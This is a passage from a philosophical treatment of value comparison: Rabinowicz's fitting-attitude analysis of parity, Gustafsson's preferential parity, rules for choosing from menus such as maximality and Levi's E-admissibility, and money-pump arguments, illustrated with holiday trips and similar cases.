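We can distinguish three of these readings by asking whether at least one of Ana and Dora is mistaken, assuming that "better" means "what one ought to prefer". If there is one correct ranking, at least one of them is mistaken, and we may eventually find out who. If "better" is vague but every sharpening is complete, at least one of them is still mistaken, but there is no fact about who. Ana is wrong on sharpenings that make Australia better, Dora is wrong on those that make South Africa better, and both are wrong on those that make the trips equally good, because they ought then to be indifferent. If both preferences are permissible, neither is mistaken.

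Suppose both women have visited both countries and heard each other's arguments. If Dora changes her mind when she learns how far apart the Australian sights are, her earlier preference probably rested on ignorance. If they still disagree, ignorance is a less likely explanation, though they might both have overlooked something. The weights behind each preference don't settle the matter either, because Broome could treat Rabinowicz's admissible weightings as different sharpenings of "better".

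In her own chapter of the 2022 book, Chang proposes a test meant to rule out vagueness. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if we decide to call banking a better career than interior design, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. She calls what is left over "resolutional remainder".

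Some defenders of vagueness attribute the remainder to the anxiety that surrounds important choices. Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling, and that it also occurs when a teacher has to judge which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Another reply, which seems fair, is that the question stays open because it is about value. If a charity gives wigs to bald people, calling a borderline applicant bald may settle whether he qualifies under its rules, but not whether he ought to have a wig. Chang objects that vagueness would then not help explain why such comparisons are hard. But it could still explain why they have no definite answer, even if it does not explain why deciding on one feels unsatisfactory.

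In any case, Chang's test would count only against vagueness, not in favour of permissible preferences in particular. She treats parity as a basic fourth relation and does not define it by preferences. Rabinowicz's model does fit her observation, because if the trips were on a par, it would be an error to call Australia better but not to come to prefer it.

Another argument for vagueness is that value words are surely vague to some extent anyway, and if that explains the hard cases, we don't need a new value relation. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, uses this to put the burden of proof on those who believe in something further. But even before they have heard of parity, most people also believe that some preferences are optional. They don't think a friend who prefers the other holiday must be mistaken, and Rabinowicz needs little more than this to define parity.

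Broome can account for much of this tolerance by saying that neither friend is *definitely* mistaken. Rabinowicz makes the stronger claim that definitely neither is mistaken. Ordinary judgements about holidays are rarely precise enough to distinguish these claims. The stronger claim is most convincing where the facts are known, each preference rests on a weighting well within the reasonable range, and neither person could give the other a reason to change her mind. It is least convincing near the edges of that range, where the two-layer model allows the vagueness view to be right.

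## What kind of attitude a permissible preference is

According to Rabinowicz, Dora can prefer Australia and Ana can prefer South Africa without either being mistaken. Whether this is possible depends on what a preference is. If Dora's preference were a belief that Australia is better, she would be mistaken whenever the trips are on a par. The model therefore needs preferences that are not beliefs about value but are still relevant to it.

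### Choosing for reasons

Gert took preferences to be dispositions to choose. To prefer Australia to South Africa is to be disposed to choose it when both are on offer, and to be indifferent is to be equally disposed to choose either. This seems to rule out gaps in a person's preferences. If Carl has to book a trip today, he will book one, and his booking appears to show which trip he was already disposed to choose.

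In 2008, Rabinowicz counted as preferences only dispositions to choose on the balance of reasons. On this view, Carl chooses Australia without preferring it if he books the trip because the offer ends at midnight, before settling how the reef weighs against the Cape.

By 2011 Rabinowicz thought that even this qualified account faced serious problems. One was his earlier worry about transitivity, that a supposed truth about the meaning of "better" rests on a mere norm for preferences. Someone can break the norm by being disposed to choose Australia over South Africa, South Africa over Canada, and Canada over Australia. She may be irrational, but even that is open to doubt, because changing the options can change how much each consideration seems to matter. The comparison with Canada might, for example, make her think about the length of the flight. Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make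 sense of someone as having preferences at all unless they are mostly transitive, but as Rabinowicz notes, this still allows exceptions.

The choice-based account is also part of the reason convincing examples of incomparability are scarce, since it is hard to see why it would ever be a mistake to weigh the reasons for two options of the same kind and choose accordingly.

Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud raised a different difficulty. Suppose Dora judges that the trips are on a par, and so denies that Australia is better. If she is still disposed to choose Australia on the balance of reasons, she seems to regard the reasons for Australia as stronger. It is unclear how she can consistently hold both views.

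We compare many things that we can't choose between. Nobody can literally choose Mozart over Haydn. We can choose to listen to Mozart's music, or to vote for him as the greatest composer of the eighteenth century, but then we are choosing between recordings or votes. Chang's main example compares Mozart with Michelangelo, so a theory of parity can't leave such cases out.

### Degrees of favouring

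To solve these problems, Rabinowicz stopped treating preference as an attitude to a pair of things and began treating it as a difference between attitudes to each. He proposed this in 2011 and defended it again in *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012). He uses "favouring" for any positive attitude to a single thing, such as liking, admiring or desiring it. Favouring comes in degrees, and to prefer Mozart to Haydn is to favour Mozart more. One person can be taller than another without anyone having compared them, and similarly Dora can prefer Australia to South Africa even if she has never thought about the two together.

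The construction begins with a set D of possible degrees of favouring. Some degrees are greater than others, and "greater than" is transitive and asymmetric. An *assignment* f gives every option x a degree f(x) from D. It determines a person's attitude to any pair of options:

- she prefers x to y if f(x) is greater than f(y);
- she is indifferent between x and y if f(x) and f(y) are the same degree;
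- she has a gap between x and y if f(x) and f(y) are different degrees and neither is greater.

Gaps are possible because degrees need not be numbers. Carl, for instance, might have these degrees:

| Trip | Carl's degree of favouring |
|---|---|
| Australia + $100 | a₂ |
| Australia | a₁ |
| South Africa | s |

Here a₂ is greater than a₁, but s is neither greater nor less than either of them. This gives Carl's original ordering. We can obtain any other ordering in the same way, by giving each group of tied options its own degree and calling one degree greater than another when its options rank higher.

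Let F be the set of permissible assignments. Each assignment in F yields an ordering, and K is the set of these orderings. The definitions of "better", "on a par" and the other relations stay the same. For example, Australia with the bonus is better than plain Australia if every permissible assignment gives it a greater degree.

F contains more information than K. Suppose Dora's brother ranks the trips exactly as she does but favours each one less, because he has little interest in travelling. Their assignments differ even though they have the same ordering. Rabinowicz admits that the value relations do not need the extra information, and suggests that we can ignore it by treating assignments as equivalent if they yield the same ordering.

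He leaves the question of how we could find out someone's degrees of favouring to the theory of measurement. We would probably have to compare the person's attitudes with each other. But comparing two attitudes does not make either of them a comparison, just as comparing two people's heights does not make height a relation between people.

Like Gert's interval model, the construction gives each option its own strength. But permissions now apply to whole assignments of strengths, so the problem with the four trips does not recur.

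### How well the new account works

Preference is now transitive by definition. If Dora favours x more than y and y more than z, she favours x more than z, because "greater than" is transitive. Rabinowicz thinks this transitivity is part of what "greater" means. Indifference is also transitive, because it means favouring two things to the same degree.

Broome has argued that all comparatives are transitive, because each means "more F than" for some F. Johan Brännmark suggested "later than", applied to times of day, as a counterexample. Nine in the morning is later than three in the morning, and nine in the evening is later still, yet three in the morning is later than nine in the evening. Rabinowicz doubts that Broome has a good answer to this, but he still thinks that "greater" and "better" are transitive because of what they mean. His view seems reasonable, since times of day form a circle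 and there is no reason to think that degrees of liking do.

However, the definition covers only the preferences of one person, whereas "better" means "what one *ought* to prefer". To show that "better" is transitive, we also need the principle that if one ought to favour x more than y, and ought to favour y more than z, then one ought to do both and whatever follows from doing both. This principle holds in the model because the model defines "better" by what all permissible assignments have in common. Someone who believes in real conflicts between obligations could reject the principle and say that one ought to favour x more than y, y more than z, and z more than x, even though nobody can do all three.

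The account also assumes that a person favours a thing to a single degree, whatever she is comparing it with. The traveller who chooses in a circle must then be either changing her mind between choices or making choices that do not express her preferences. Both descriptions are plausible for many people. But if how much she favours Australia depends on the alternative, there is no single degree to which she favours it, and the definition of preference does not apply to her.

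According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fitting-attitude theories are now usually accounts of what value *is*, not of what words like "better" mean. A defender of such an account might therefore argue that it only has to be consistent with the truths about the meaning of "better", and doesn't have to derive them all from its definitions.

Rabinowicz thinks incomparability becomes easier to find because some pairs call for very different kinds of favouring. We admire both Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, but for such different things and in such different ways that he thinks it would be hopeless to ask which we admire more. If our degrees of admiration are incommensurable in every permissible assignment, Newton and Mother Teresa are incomparable.

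Newton and Mother Teresa are a much better example than Mozart and the rain in Oslo, since both are people and both are admirable. The example establishes that a gap between them can be permissible, and so that they can be weakly incomparable. But it does not clearly show that a gap is *required*. A physics teacher who says she admires Newton more is not obviously making a mistake. Rabinowicz also allows some comparisons across kinds, since we plausibly favour something we greatly admire more than something we mildly like. Similarly, it seems fair to admire Newton more than a neighbour who is a little kinder than most, even though the neighbour's kindness calls for the same sort of admiration as Mother Teresa's. If such comparisons are possible, a difference in kind isn't enough to rule out comparing Newton with Mother Teresa.

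The example helps even less with the trips. People want a trip to Australia in much the same way as they want a trip to South Africa, so required gaps are still just as hard to find for options like these.

The new account works best for composers, because we can admire Mozart and Haydn without being able to choose between them. It can also distinguish more specific value relations. If we consider only admiration, the definition of "better" becomes a definition of "more admirable", and if only desire, "more desirable". In 2009, Rabinowicz had already tried a version based on appropriate emotions.

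If preferring Australia meant being disposed to choose it for good reasons, a permissible preference would be close to a permissible choice. But when preference is less closely connected with choice, someone might favour Australia more and still wonder which trip to choose. To learn anything about choice from K, we therefore need a further principle connecting what people may favour with what they may choose.

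### Preferring one of two things one judges to be on a par

Rabinowicz has a reply to Reisner and Stroud that works even on the choice-based account. Suppose Dora gives wildlife a weight of 0.5, which puts Australia ahead, but knows that a weight of 0.3 would be just as reasonable and would put South Africa ahead. She can then regard the reasons for Australia as stronger on her own weighting but deny that Australia is better, because nobody has to share that weighting.

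He thinks degrees of favouring make the reply simpler. Dora has one attitude to Australia and another to South Africa. Neither attitude compares the trips, so having both does not commit her to any view about which is better.

Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, discusses the objection that if strict preferences involve judgements that one thing is better than another, then Rabinowicz's definition of parity conflicts with our intuitive understanding of it. Rossi examines three replies from Rabinowicz and argues that they all fail.

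Separate attitudes might not be enough, because Rabinowicz still wants each attitude to be based on reasons. If Dora favours each trip as much as she thinks the reasons warrant, and favours Australia more, then she presumably thinks the reasons warrant favouring it more. So she still believes that one trip warrants more favour, even though this comparison is no longer part of her preference.

Rabinowicz could answer that the reasons for an option permit a person to favour it to a range of degrees. Dora may think that the reasons for Australia allow her to favour it as much as she does, and would also have allowed her to favour it less. She then need not believe that they are stronger than the reasons for South Africa. But her reasons no longer fully explain why she favours Australia more. If preferences are like whims, people can easily have them between things they judge to be on a par,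 but we can learn little about value from whims. The more closely preferences follow reasons, the more they resemble judgements about what is better.

Rossi's own solution defines parity in terms of preferences that are only *relatively* permissible, rather than permissible without qualification. He bases this on the distinction between sufficient and decisive reasons. As these terms are usually understood, a sufficient reason makes a preference permissible, and a decisive reason makes it a mistake not to have the preference.

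One way to apply the idea to the trips is to consider reasons relative to a weighting. There is decisive reason to prefer Australia relative to a weight of 0.5 for wildlife, and decisive reason to prefer South Africa relative to a weight of 0.3. Since neither weighting is compulsory, there is no decisive reason for either preference overall. Dora can therefore judge that Australia is better relative to her weighting and that the trips are on a par overall.

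Some standpoints might be less strict. A traveller who thinks only that wildlife and food both matter a good deal might have sufficient reason for either preference and decisive reason for neither. We could then distinguish four kinds of parity between x and y, by asking whether any reasonable standpoint gives decisive reason for each preference:

| Decisive reason to prefer x from some standpoint? | Decisive reason to prefer y from some standpoint? |
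|---|---|
| yes | yes |
| yes | no, only sufficient reason |
| no, only sufficient reason | yes |
| no, only sufficient reason | no, only sufficient reason |

K does not record these differences, since all four kinds involve opposite preferences. Rossi also uses the distinction between sufficient and decisive reasons to produce a classification with more types than Rabinowicz's fifteen.

Relative permission would change what K represents. If Dora's and Ana's preferences are permissible only relative to their weightings, then neither belongs to a set of orderings that are permissible without qualification. K would have to be the set of orderings that are permissible from some reasonable standpoint, which is close to Chang's set of legitimate utility functions. The formal definitions would still work, but we could no longer say simply that Dora makes no mistake in preferring Australia. That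 seems a lot to give up to avoid an objection that depends on a disputed assumption about preferences.

### Gustafsson's preferential parity

Rabinowicz obtains fifteen value relations from four attitudes by asking which attitudes are permissible as well as which are required. In 2013 Johan Gustafsson objected that value relations and preference relations should match one to one. "Better" matches preferring, "equally good" matches indifference, and "incomparable" matches having a preferential gap. He therefore argues that parity should match a separate attitude, which he calls *preferential parity*. On his analysis, two things are on a par if and only if one ought to hold them in preferential parity. In *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences* (2014), Rossi sets out two arguments for this view and rejects both.

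Gustafsson argues that the case for parity between values applies equally to preferences. If the small-improvement argument succeeds, it shows that one need not prefer x to y, prefer y to x or be indifferent between them. The chaining argument adds that one ought not to have a gap between them. Gustafsson suggests that if the corresponding claims about value support a fourth relation, these claims should support a further attitude. He thinks the objections carry over too. If parity between values is just a combination of more familiar relations, the same is true of parity between preferences. He takes no side on whether parity exists, and argues only that either both values and preferences allow for parity or neither does.

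But the claims about preference do not call for a new attitude. Even if one need not prefer x, need not prefer y and need not be indifferent, each of these attitudes may still be permissible. Rossi (2015), in *Value and Preference Relations*, considers a stronger version of the argument, which Rabinowicz suggested to him. In this version, one is not *permitted* to prefer x, to prefer y or to be indifferent, yet one is permitted not to have a gap. That would call for a new attitude, because none of the familiar ones would be a permissible alternative to a gap. Rossi finds this premise much less plausible than the original one. In the case of the trips, it would imply that Ana and Dora are both making a mistake.

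He also doubts that the chaining argument applies to preferences. A small change in one respect might make it permissible, though not compulsory, to have a gap in one's preferences where nobody could reasonably have had one before. He notes that anyone who accepts this must also weaken Chang's principle about value. On the weakened version, if two things are fully comparable, a small change in one respect leaves them comparable, but perhaps not fully. The chaining argument then stops after one step, because the weakened principle applies only to fully comparable things.

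Rossi's main complaint is that Gustafsson never says what preferential parity is. There are several possibilities:

- If preferences are value judgements, holding two things in preferential parity is judging that they are on a par. The match with value is then perfect, but the analysis is circular. It tells us that things are on a par if and only if we ought to judge that they are on a par.
- If preferences are differences in degrees of favouring, preferential parity is favouring two things to degrees that are themselves on a par. Rossi tries to explain this by adapting an idea of Chang's, that the difference between such degrees is not zero but favours neither side. He adapts Carlson's criticism of Chang in reply. We can't make sense of such a difference without either bringing back a difference that does favour one side or turning preferential parity into a gap.
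- Preferential parity could consist in favouring either one of the things more than the other, no matter which. But this assumes that parity is a combination of familiar relations, and Gustafsson wants to leave that question open. It also conflicts with another principle of his. When none of the familiar value relations holds between two things, he says, one is not required to have one or other of the corresponding preferences. On this proposal one *would* be required to prefer one or the other.

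Gustafsson replies that an analysis of value need not explain preferences. This would be fair if we already had reason to believe in the one-to-one match, but his argument was meant to give us that reason. Perhaps the most natural candidate for preferential parity is being torn between two things one knows well, but Rabinowicz already counts someone who is torn and cannot resolve the conflict as having a preferential gap.

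Gustafsson's other argument is that his analysis can also allow people to prefer either trip. He thinks that someone can hold two things "weakly" in preferential parity and also prefer one of them. So, on his view, even if one ought to have a single attitude to things on a par, other attitudes can still be permissible.

Rossi accepts that a required attitude excludes only the attitudes that are incompatible with it. But preference, indifference and a gap exclude each other, and he sees no independent reason why preferential parity should be different. Gustafsson appeals to an intuitive notion of weak parity, on which one thing might be slightly better than another without being strictly better. Rossi thinks this notion is either incoherent or describes some further relation, such as approximate equality. The matching attitude would then be approximate indifference, which would not make a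 strict preference permissible.

He adds that the proposal would undermine Gustafsson's own principle that preference relations and value relations match one to one. Suppose Dora can hold the trips in preferential parity and also prefer Australia. This combination is itself a preference relation, so some value relation should match it. One thing would then have to be both on a par with another and better than it. But when two things are on a par, neither is better. Gustafsson must therefore either give up the one-to-one match or deny that one may prefer either of two things on a par.

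He could reply that parity in the weak sense is compatible with one item being better than the other. But he would then have to add that neither trip is better, to describe the trips, and that either preference is permissible, to account for the travellers. These additions already make the trips on a par by Rabinowicz's definition, so the special attitude would add little to the explanation.

### Whether attitudes explain value

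Both analyses assume that we can explain value relations by the attitudes we ought to have. Chang rejects this assumption. She thinks that how two things compare is a separate question from how one ought to respond to them in a choice. The answers may be closely connected, but we need substantive arguments, not just the meaning of "better", to show how.

Her example is *satisficing*, the view that it is sometimes no mistake to choose a good enough option over a better one. She does not find satisficing attractive. But if "better" meant "what it would be a mistake not to choose", as Gert suggested, satisficing would be self-contradictory, and she doubts that a definition can refute it so easily.

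The example is less of a problem for an analysis in terms of favouring. A diner can favour the lobster more than the soup, agree that anyone who knows both dishes ought to favour it more, and still order the soup because it is good enough. We can describe her just by separating how much she favours a dish from whether she chooses it, as Rabinowicz's later account does.

Chang's general view is harder to answer. She could agree that we ought to prefer the better trip but say that this is *because* it is better, whereas on the fitting-attitude analysis it is better because we ought to prefer it. This disagreement may matter less to the model than it seems to. Even if Chang is right, it could still be true that x is better than y exactly when every permissible ordering ranks x above y, and that x and y are on a par exactly when opposite preferences are permissible. Rabinowicz's definitions would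 then become claims about how value and permissible preference correspond. His formal results would still hold, but we would need another account of what parity is.

### Whether everyone ought to respond alike

The fitting-attitude analysis can also seem to demand too much uniformity. If everyone ought to prefer whatever is better, two people who know the same things and respond correctly should have the same preferences. Yet Nadia, who has spent twenty years restoring her village's bell tower, may care most about that tower, while Omar cares most about one in his own village, and neither seems to be making a mistake.

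A single ordering cannot allow for this, even if it has gaps, because everyone would have to share its preferences and its gaps. A set of permissible orderings can allow for it if the towers are on a par, which they may well be, since old buildings differ in age, beauty, condition and much else.

But this helps only when the towers are on a par. If they are equally good, every permissible ordering ties them, and Nadia ought to be indifferent. If Omar's is better, even slightly, she ought to prefer that his tower survives. The same difficulty arose with the drowning friend and the drowning stranger, whose rescues seem equally good even to someone who fittingly prefers one.

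One could respond that how much it is fitting to care about a thing depends partly on one's connection to it, much as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. Nadia and Omar could then fittingly have different preferences even about equally good towers. But equally good things are tied in every ordering in K, so K would leave out some fitting preferences. If we gave each person a separate set of permissible orderings, "better" would mean "better from Nadia's position" or "better from Omar's".

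Alternatively, we could describe the options more fully. Nadia may prefer *restoring the tower she has looked after for twenty years* to *giving money for a tower she has never seen*, rather than preferring a world in which her tower survives. These options need not be equally good even if the towers are, and Omar faces a different pair. The model can accept this unchanged, since K can rank options described in any amount of detail. This approach works less well if Nadia has no part in the work and simply hopes that her tower is the one that survives. She and Omar then have opposite preferences about the same two outcomes, and if those outcomes are equally good, the model still implies that both of them are mistaken.

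## Choosing from a menu, once and repeatedly

Someone who has to book a trip cannot choose the best one if no trip is best. K determines how the trips compare, but we need a further rule for which ones she may choose. Rabinowicz compares five rules and does not commit to any of them.

### Five rules

The traditional rule is to choose an *optimal* option, one at least as good as everything else on the menu, but often there is none. Suppose K contains just Ana's, Ben's and Dora's orderings of the four trips. The two trips with the bonus are on a par, so neither is optimal. The plain trips aren't optimal either, because each is worse than the same trip with the bonus.

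Optimality can be too strict even when an optimal option exists. Of the two Australian trips, only the one with the free museum pass is optimal. But a traveller who never visits museums may be indifferent between them and so rank them joint first. Rabinowicz, who owes the point to Gert, asks why the trip without the pass should then be unworthy of choice.

The other four rules ask for less:

| Rule | What it requires of x | Can it leave nothing to choose from a finite menu? |
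|---|---|---|
| Optimal | every permissible ordering ranks x at least as high as each alternative | yes |
| Weakly optimal | some permissible ordering ranks x at least as high as each alternative | yes |
| Strongly maximal | some permissible ordering has no alternative above x | no |
| Maximal | no alternative is better than x | no |
| Chang's rule | x is comparable with every alternative and worse than none | yes |

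An option is maximal if, for each alternative, there is some ordering in which that alternative does not beat it. This ordering can differ from one alternative to the next, whereas strong maximality requires a single ordering in which no alternative beats the option.

Chang calls her view comparativism. She thinks a positive relation between the options justifies a choice, and that this relation may be parity or one of the three traditional relations. If two options are incomparable, no such relation justifies choosing either.

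Every optimal option is weakly optimal, every weakly optimal option is strongly maximal, and every strongly maximal option is maximal. Chang's rule also lies between weak optimality and maximality, but neither it nor strong maximality implies the other. If K contains no gaps, strong maximality is the same as weak optimality, and Chang's rule is the same as maximality.

Carl's ordering shows how a rule can leave nothing to choose. If it is the only permissible ordering, and the menu is Australia with the bonus, plain Australia and South Africa, then no trip is optimal or even weakly optimal, because Carl ranks none at least as high as both of the others. No trip satisfies Chang's rule either, since South Africa is incomparable with both Australian trips. But South Africa and Australia with the bonus are both strongly maximal. A finite menu always contains a strongly maximal option. If we start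 with any option and keep moving to one ranked above it by a given permissible ordering, transitivity ensures that we never return to an earlier option. Since the menu is finite, we eventually reach an option with nothing above it.

Rabinowicz restates Chang's rule as the requirement that, for each alternative, some permissible ordering ranks x at least as high. This is slightly stricter than her rule. Suppose K contains three orderings. The first ranks x above y and leaves z unranked, the second ranks y above z and leaves x unranked, and the third ranks z above x and leaves y unranked. Every pair is comparable and no option is worse than another, so Chang's rule allows all three. The restated rule allows none of them, because no ordering ranks x at least as high as z, y at least as high as x, or z at least as high as y. Rabinowicz says the rule always allows at least one option if no two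 options are incomparable, which is true of Chang's wording but not of his own.

### A compromise that never comes first

Suppose a safari scores 10 for wildlife and 0 for food, a cookery course scores 0 and 10, and a cruise scores 4 for both. Every wildlife weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, and food gets the rest.

| Wildlife weight | Safari | Cookery course | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
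| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The cruise beats the safari when wildlife's weight is below 0.4, and it beats the cookery course when that weight is above 0.6. Any two of the three are therefore on a par. But the better of the safari and the cookery course always scores at least 5, so the cruise never comes first, just as Canada never did among the three countries. Allowing more extreme weights would not change this.

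A partial order leaves all three options unranked, so a rule that uses only the partial order has to allow the cruise. Chang's rule also allows it, but weak optimality and strong maximality forbid it.

The case for forbidding a traveller to choose the cruise is that, whatever reasonable weighting she adopts, something else on the menu is better. To defend the cruise against the safari she must say that food matters more, and to defend it against the cookery course she must say that wildlife matters more. Each defence is reasonable, but she cannot consistently give both. Rabinowicz also wonders whether choosing such an option could be justified.

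Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends this verdict with a political example. Two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, phased withdrawal second and leaving at once third, and Tony's ranking is the reverse. They agree about how good each possible outcome would be, but not about how likely it is. Suppose each man's favourite policy scores 1 and his least favourite 0. Phased withdrawal is "second worst" if it scores below 0.5 for both, and in that case no weighted average of their scores puts it first. Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, one may choose an option only if it comes first on at least one permissible scoring, so phased withdrawal is forbidden. Since these scores rank every pair of options, his rule amounts to weak optimality.

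If all weighted averages are permissible, a compromise is excluded exactly when its two scores add up to less than 1. Levi instead treats being second worst as the exact test, but a compromise that scores 0.4 for George and 0.55 for Tony is excluded without being second worst. An equal weighting gives it 0.475 and each extreme 0.5, and any other weighting puts it further behind the higher-scoring extreme.

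Levi's rule makes permission depend heavily on the menu. If only the cruise and the safari are available, a traveller may choose the cruise, and likewise if only the cruise and the cookery course are. When all three are available she may not. This violates two conditions that economists often impose on choice:

- *Property β*: if two options are both permitted on one menu, a larger menu permits both or neither.
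- *Property γ*: an option that is permitted on each of two menus is also permitted when we combine them.

Maximality also violates property β, so the property is not a good reason to prefer it. Plain Australia and South Africa are both maximal when they are the only options. If the menu also includes Australia with the bonus, South Africa is still maximal but plain Australia is not. Anyone who accepts both maximality and the small-improvement argument therefore has to give up property β.

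Property γ distinguishes the rules, because maximality satisfies it and Levi's rule does not. The property is plausible if we can assess an option by comparing it with its alternatives one at a time. We can't assess the cruise this way, because it beats each alternative only on weightings that rank it below the other one. It seems reasonable to accept the violation in order to test whether a single set of priorities can support the choice.

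### Is it enough that nothing is better?

Sen is the best-known defender of maximality. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines that terrorists plan to destroy the empty historic city of Nineveh and also to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Even after reasoning as carefully as anyone could, he may conclude that neither option is at least as good as the other, and he could then sensibly choose either. He could still rank many other pairs, such as the loss of Nineveh and the loss of all of Syria.

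Sen allows that a gap may also be tentative, because someone still lacks information or has not finished thinking. Maximality applies in that case too. Buridan's ass starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the ass should have eaten one.

These examples count against requiring an optimal option, but they do not support choosing the cruise. If it is permissible to rank either Nineveh or the thousand lives first, each choice is weakly optimal as well as maximal. The same holds for the haystacks if each is favored by some reasonable estimate. To defend the cruise, Sen would need a case in which no reasonable ranking puts the chosen option first.

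Two better defences of the cruise both change K. One is that someone might refuse to weigh wildlife against food at all, leaving all three options unranked. If her ordering is permissible, the cruise becomes strongly maximal, because her ordering ranks nothing above it, but it is still not weakly optimal. This defence is doubtful if she accepts that the weight should be somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, since she then knows that at each weight in that range, some other option beats the cruise.

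The other defence is that a traveller may care about balance. If she ranks the options by the lower of their two scores, the cruise comes first, because it gets 4 and the extremes get 0. This seems to be why many people find the cruise a sensible choice. If it is reasonable to rank trips this way, the mistake was to assume that every permissible ordering comes from a weighted average.

In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) makes the opposite objection to maximality, that it counts too many choices as justified. In *Sophie's Choice*, neither child's survival is better than the other's, so maximality implies that Sophie has a justified choice. Jitendranath finds this unacceptable because he takes a hard choice to be one in which no option is justified, and he thinks Sophie's is plainly a hard choice.

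He supports the objection with a theorem. He assumes that if a menu is not a hard choice, and choosing between a new option and anything one might pick from that menu is not a hard choice either, then adding the new option cannot create one. Together with maximality, this implies that hard choices never exist. But maximality already implies this for finite menus and a partial order, because there is always a maximal option, so the theorem adds little to the disagreement about Sophie. The guard will kill both children if she refuses to choose, so Sen can say that saving either is justified compared with refusing. That does not make the choice less terrible or give her a reason to save one child rather than the other.

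Jitendranath replies that the prospect of starving gives the ass a reason to rank the haystacks as equally good, in which case both are optimal. But the fact that both haystacks are better than starving doesn't settle how they compare with each other. The small-improvement argument could still show that they are not equally good. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) later conclude that arguments of this kind need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

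### Swapping one trip for another

A rule for single choices is not enough when choices come in sequence. Suppose a traveller has a ticket for Australia with the $100 bonus. She swaps it for the South African trip, and later swaps that for the Australian trip without the bonus. If she had kept her first ticket, she would have had the same trip and $100 more.

Each swap was between trips that are on a par. Ana ranks South Africa first on the earlier menu, and Dora ranks plain Australia first on the later one, so both swaps satisfy every rule except optimality. If the chooser now pays $50 to get the bonus back, she has the ticket she started with and $50 less, and she could repeat the cycle.

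Acting on one ordering throughout prevents the loss. Suppose she accepts a swap only if a fixed permissible ordering ranks the new trip at least as high as the old one. To accept both swaps, the ordering would have to rank

1. South Africa at least as high as Australia with the bonus;
2. plain Australia at least as high as South Africa;
3. and so, by transitivity, plain Australia at least as high as Australia with the bonus.

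Every permissible ordering ranks Australia with the bonus above Australia without it. Ana would accept the first swap and refuse the second, while Ben and Dora would refuse the first. The traveller loses $100 by following Ana's ordering in the morning and Dora's in the afternoon.

Carl has to be more careful, because he has a gap at each swap. If he treats a gap as permission to swap, he can lose the bonus without changing his ordering. He avoids this by swapping only for a trip he ranks at least as high as the one he has.

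Sequences like this are the basis of *money-pump arguments*. These are meant to show that anyone who violates some requirement of rationality would, in some situation, pay for something she could have had for free, even if she foresaw every choice (Gustafsson 2022). In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend, among other things, the requirement that preferences have no gaps.

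The argument is weaker against gaps than against circular preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a positive reason for each swap, whereas the traveller with gaps may accept or refuse each one. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* therefore calls the money pump for gaps "non-forcing", and proposes blocking it with a policy of never choosing an option if you earlier turned down one you prefer to it. Under this policy, a traveller who has given up Australia with the bonus may keep South Africa but may not take Australia without the bonus.

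The essay also proves that the policy never requires anyone to act against her preferences, if those preferences are transitive, she knows which swaps are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. In the trips example, the policy rules out plain Australia and leaves South Africa. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred plain Australia to South Africa. But then she would prefer Australia with the bonus to both, and with foresight she would never have given it up.

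The policy depends on foresight. Suppose the South African trip falls through unexpectedly, leaving her only plain Australia and the weekend at the airport hotel. Both are worse than the trip she gave up, so the policy forbids both, though she should obviously go to Australia. The policy needs an exception for cases in which no remaining option is as good as the one she turned down.

The policy gives her more freedom than acting on a single complete ordering would. Suppose she gives up Australia with the bonus for plain South Africa, and can then exchange plain South Africa for either trip with the bonus. The policy lets her choose Australia with the bonus. No single permissible ordering allows both choices, because it would have to rank plain South Africa at least as high as Australia with the bonus, and Australia with the bonus at least as high as South Africa with the bonus. Yet she has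 lost nothing, since she ends up with the ticket she started with.

The same freedom means that a traveller who chooses between the safari and the cruise, and then between her choice and the cookery course, can still end up with the cruise. The policy allows this because the cruise is not worse than anything she turned down. Someone who agrees with Levi would need a stricter policy, which requires the final choice to come first, in some permissible ordering, among all the options that were available along the way. Acting on one ordering without gaps satisfies the stricter policy.

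### Changing one's mind

The proof about refusing options rejected earlier assumes that preferences stay the same. Suppose instead that the traveller shares Ana's ordering in the morning but Dora's in the afternoon, because she has come to care more about wildlife. She now prefers plain Australia to the South African trip she holds, but the policy requires her to keep South Africa because of a ticket she no longer has.

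John Broome's view fits this case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that choosing law over music also commits a person to choosing law over a slightly worse career in music. She may still change course if she repudiates her earlier choice. This leaves her worse off than she might have been, but Broome denies that it is always irrational. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. On this view, the traveller loses $100 by changing her mind. If she had expected to change it, she should have kept the better ticket.

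Other replies try to explain why people should seldom switch. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that careers need sustained commitment, so someone who keeps switching gets little of what made either career worth choosing. Choosing a career may also change how much its rivals appeal to her. Chang thinks that when the reasons we are given do not settle a choice between options on a par, we can create a new reason to stick with one of them by committing to it. Hsieh's point works well for careers but hardly applies to tickets, which lose no value when they are exchanged. Chang's could apply to both, but it applies to the traveller only if she has committed to South Africa and not merely picked it.

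Jitendranath questions whether exploitability shows irrationality. His example is someone who prefers x to y but is indifferent between y and z and between x and z. If all three are on the menu, x and z are both optimal, so choosing either seems rational. Yet she might pay $4 to exchange y for x, accept $1 to exchange x for z, and accept another $1 to exchange z for y. She would then have y again and $2 less than she started with. The example does not apply to anyone whose preferences fit Rabinowicz's model, because the model requires indifference to be transitive.

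## Choosing under risk

Suppose a travel agency offers a choice between the cruise for certain and a coin toss that yields either the safari or the cookery course. An ordering that ranks the safari first, the cruise second and the course last does not settle which offer to prefer. If the cruise is almost as good as the safari, the toss looks like a poor risk, but if the cruise is barely better than the course, the toss looks attractive. To rank gambles, we need to know how much better one prize is than another.

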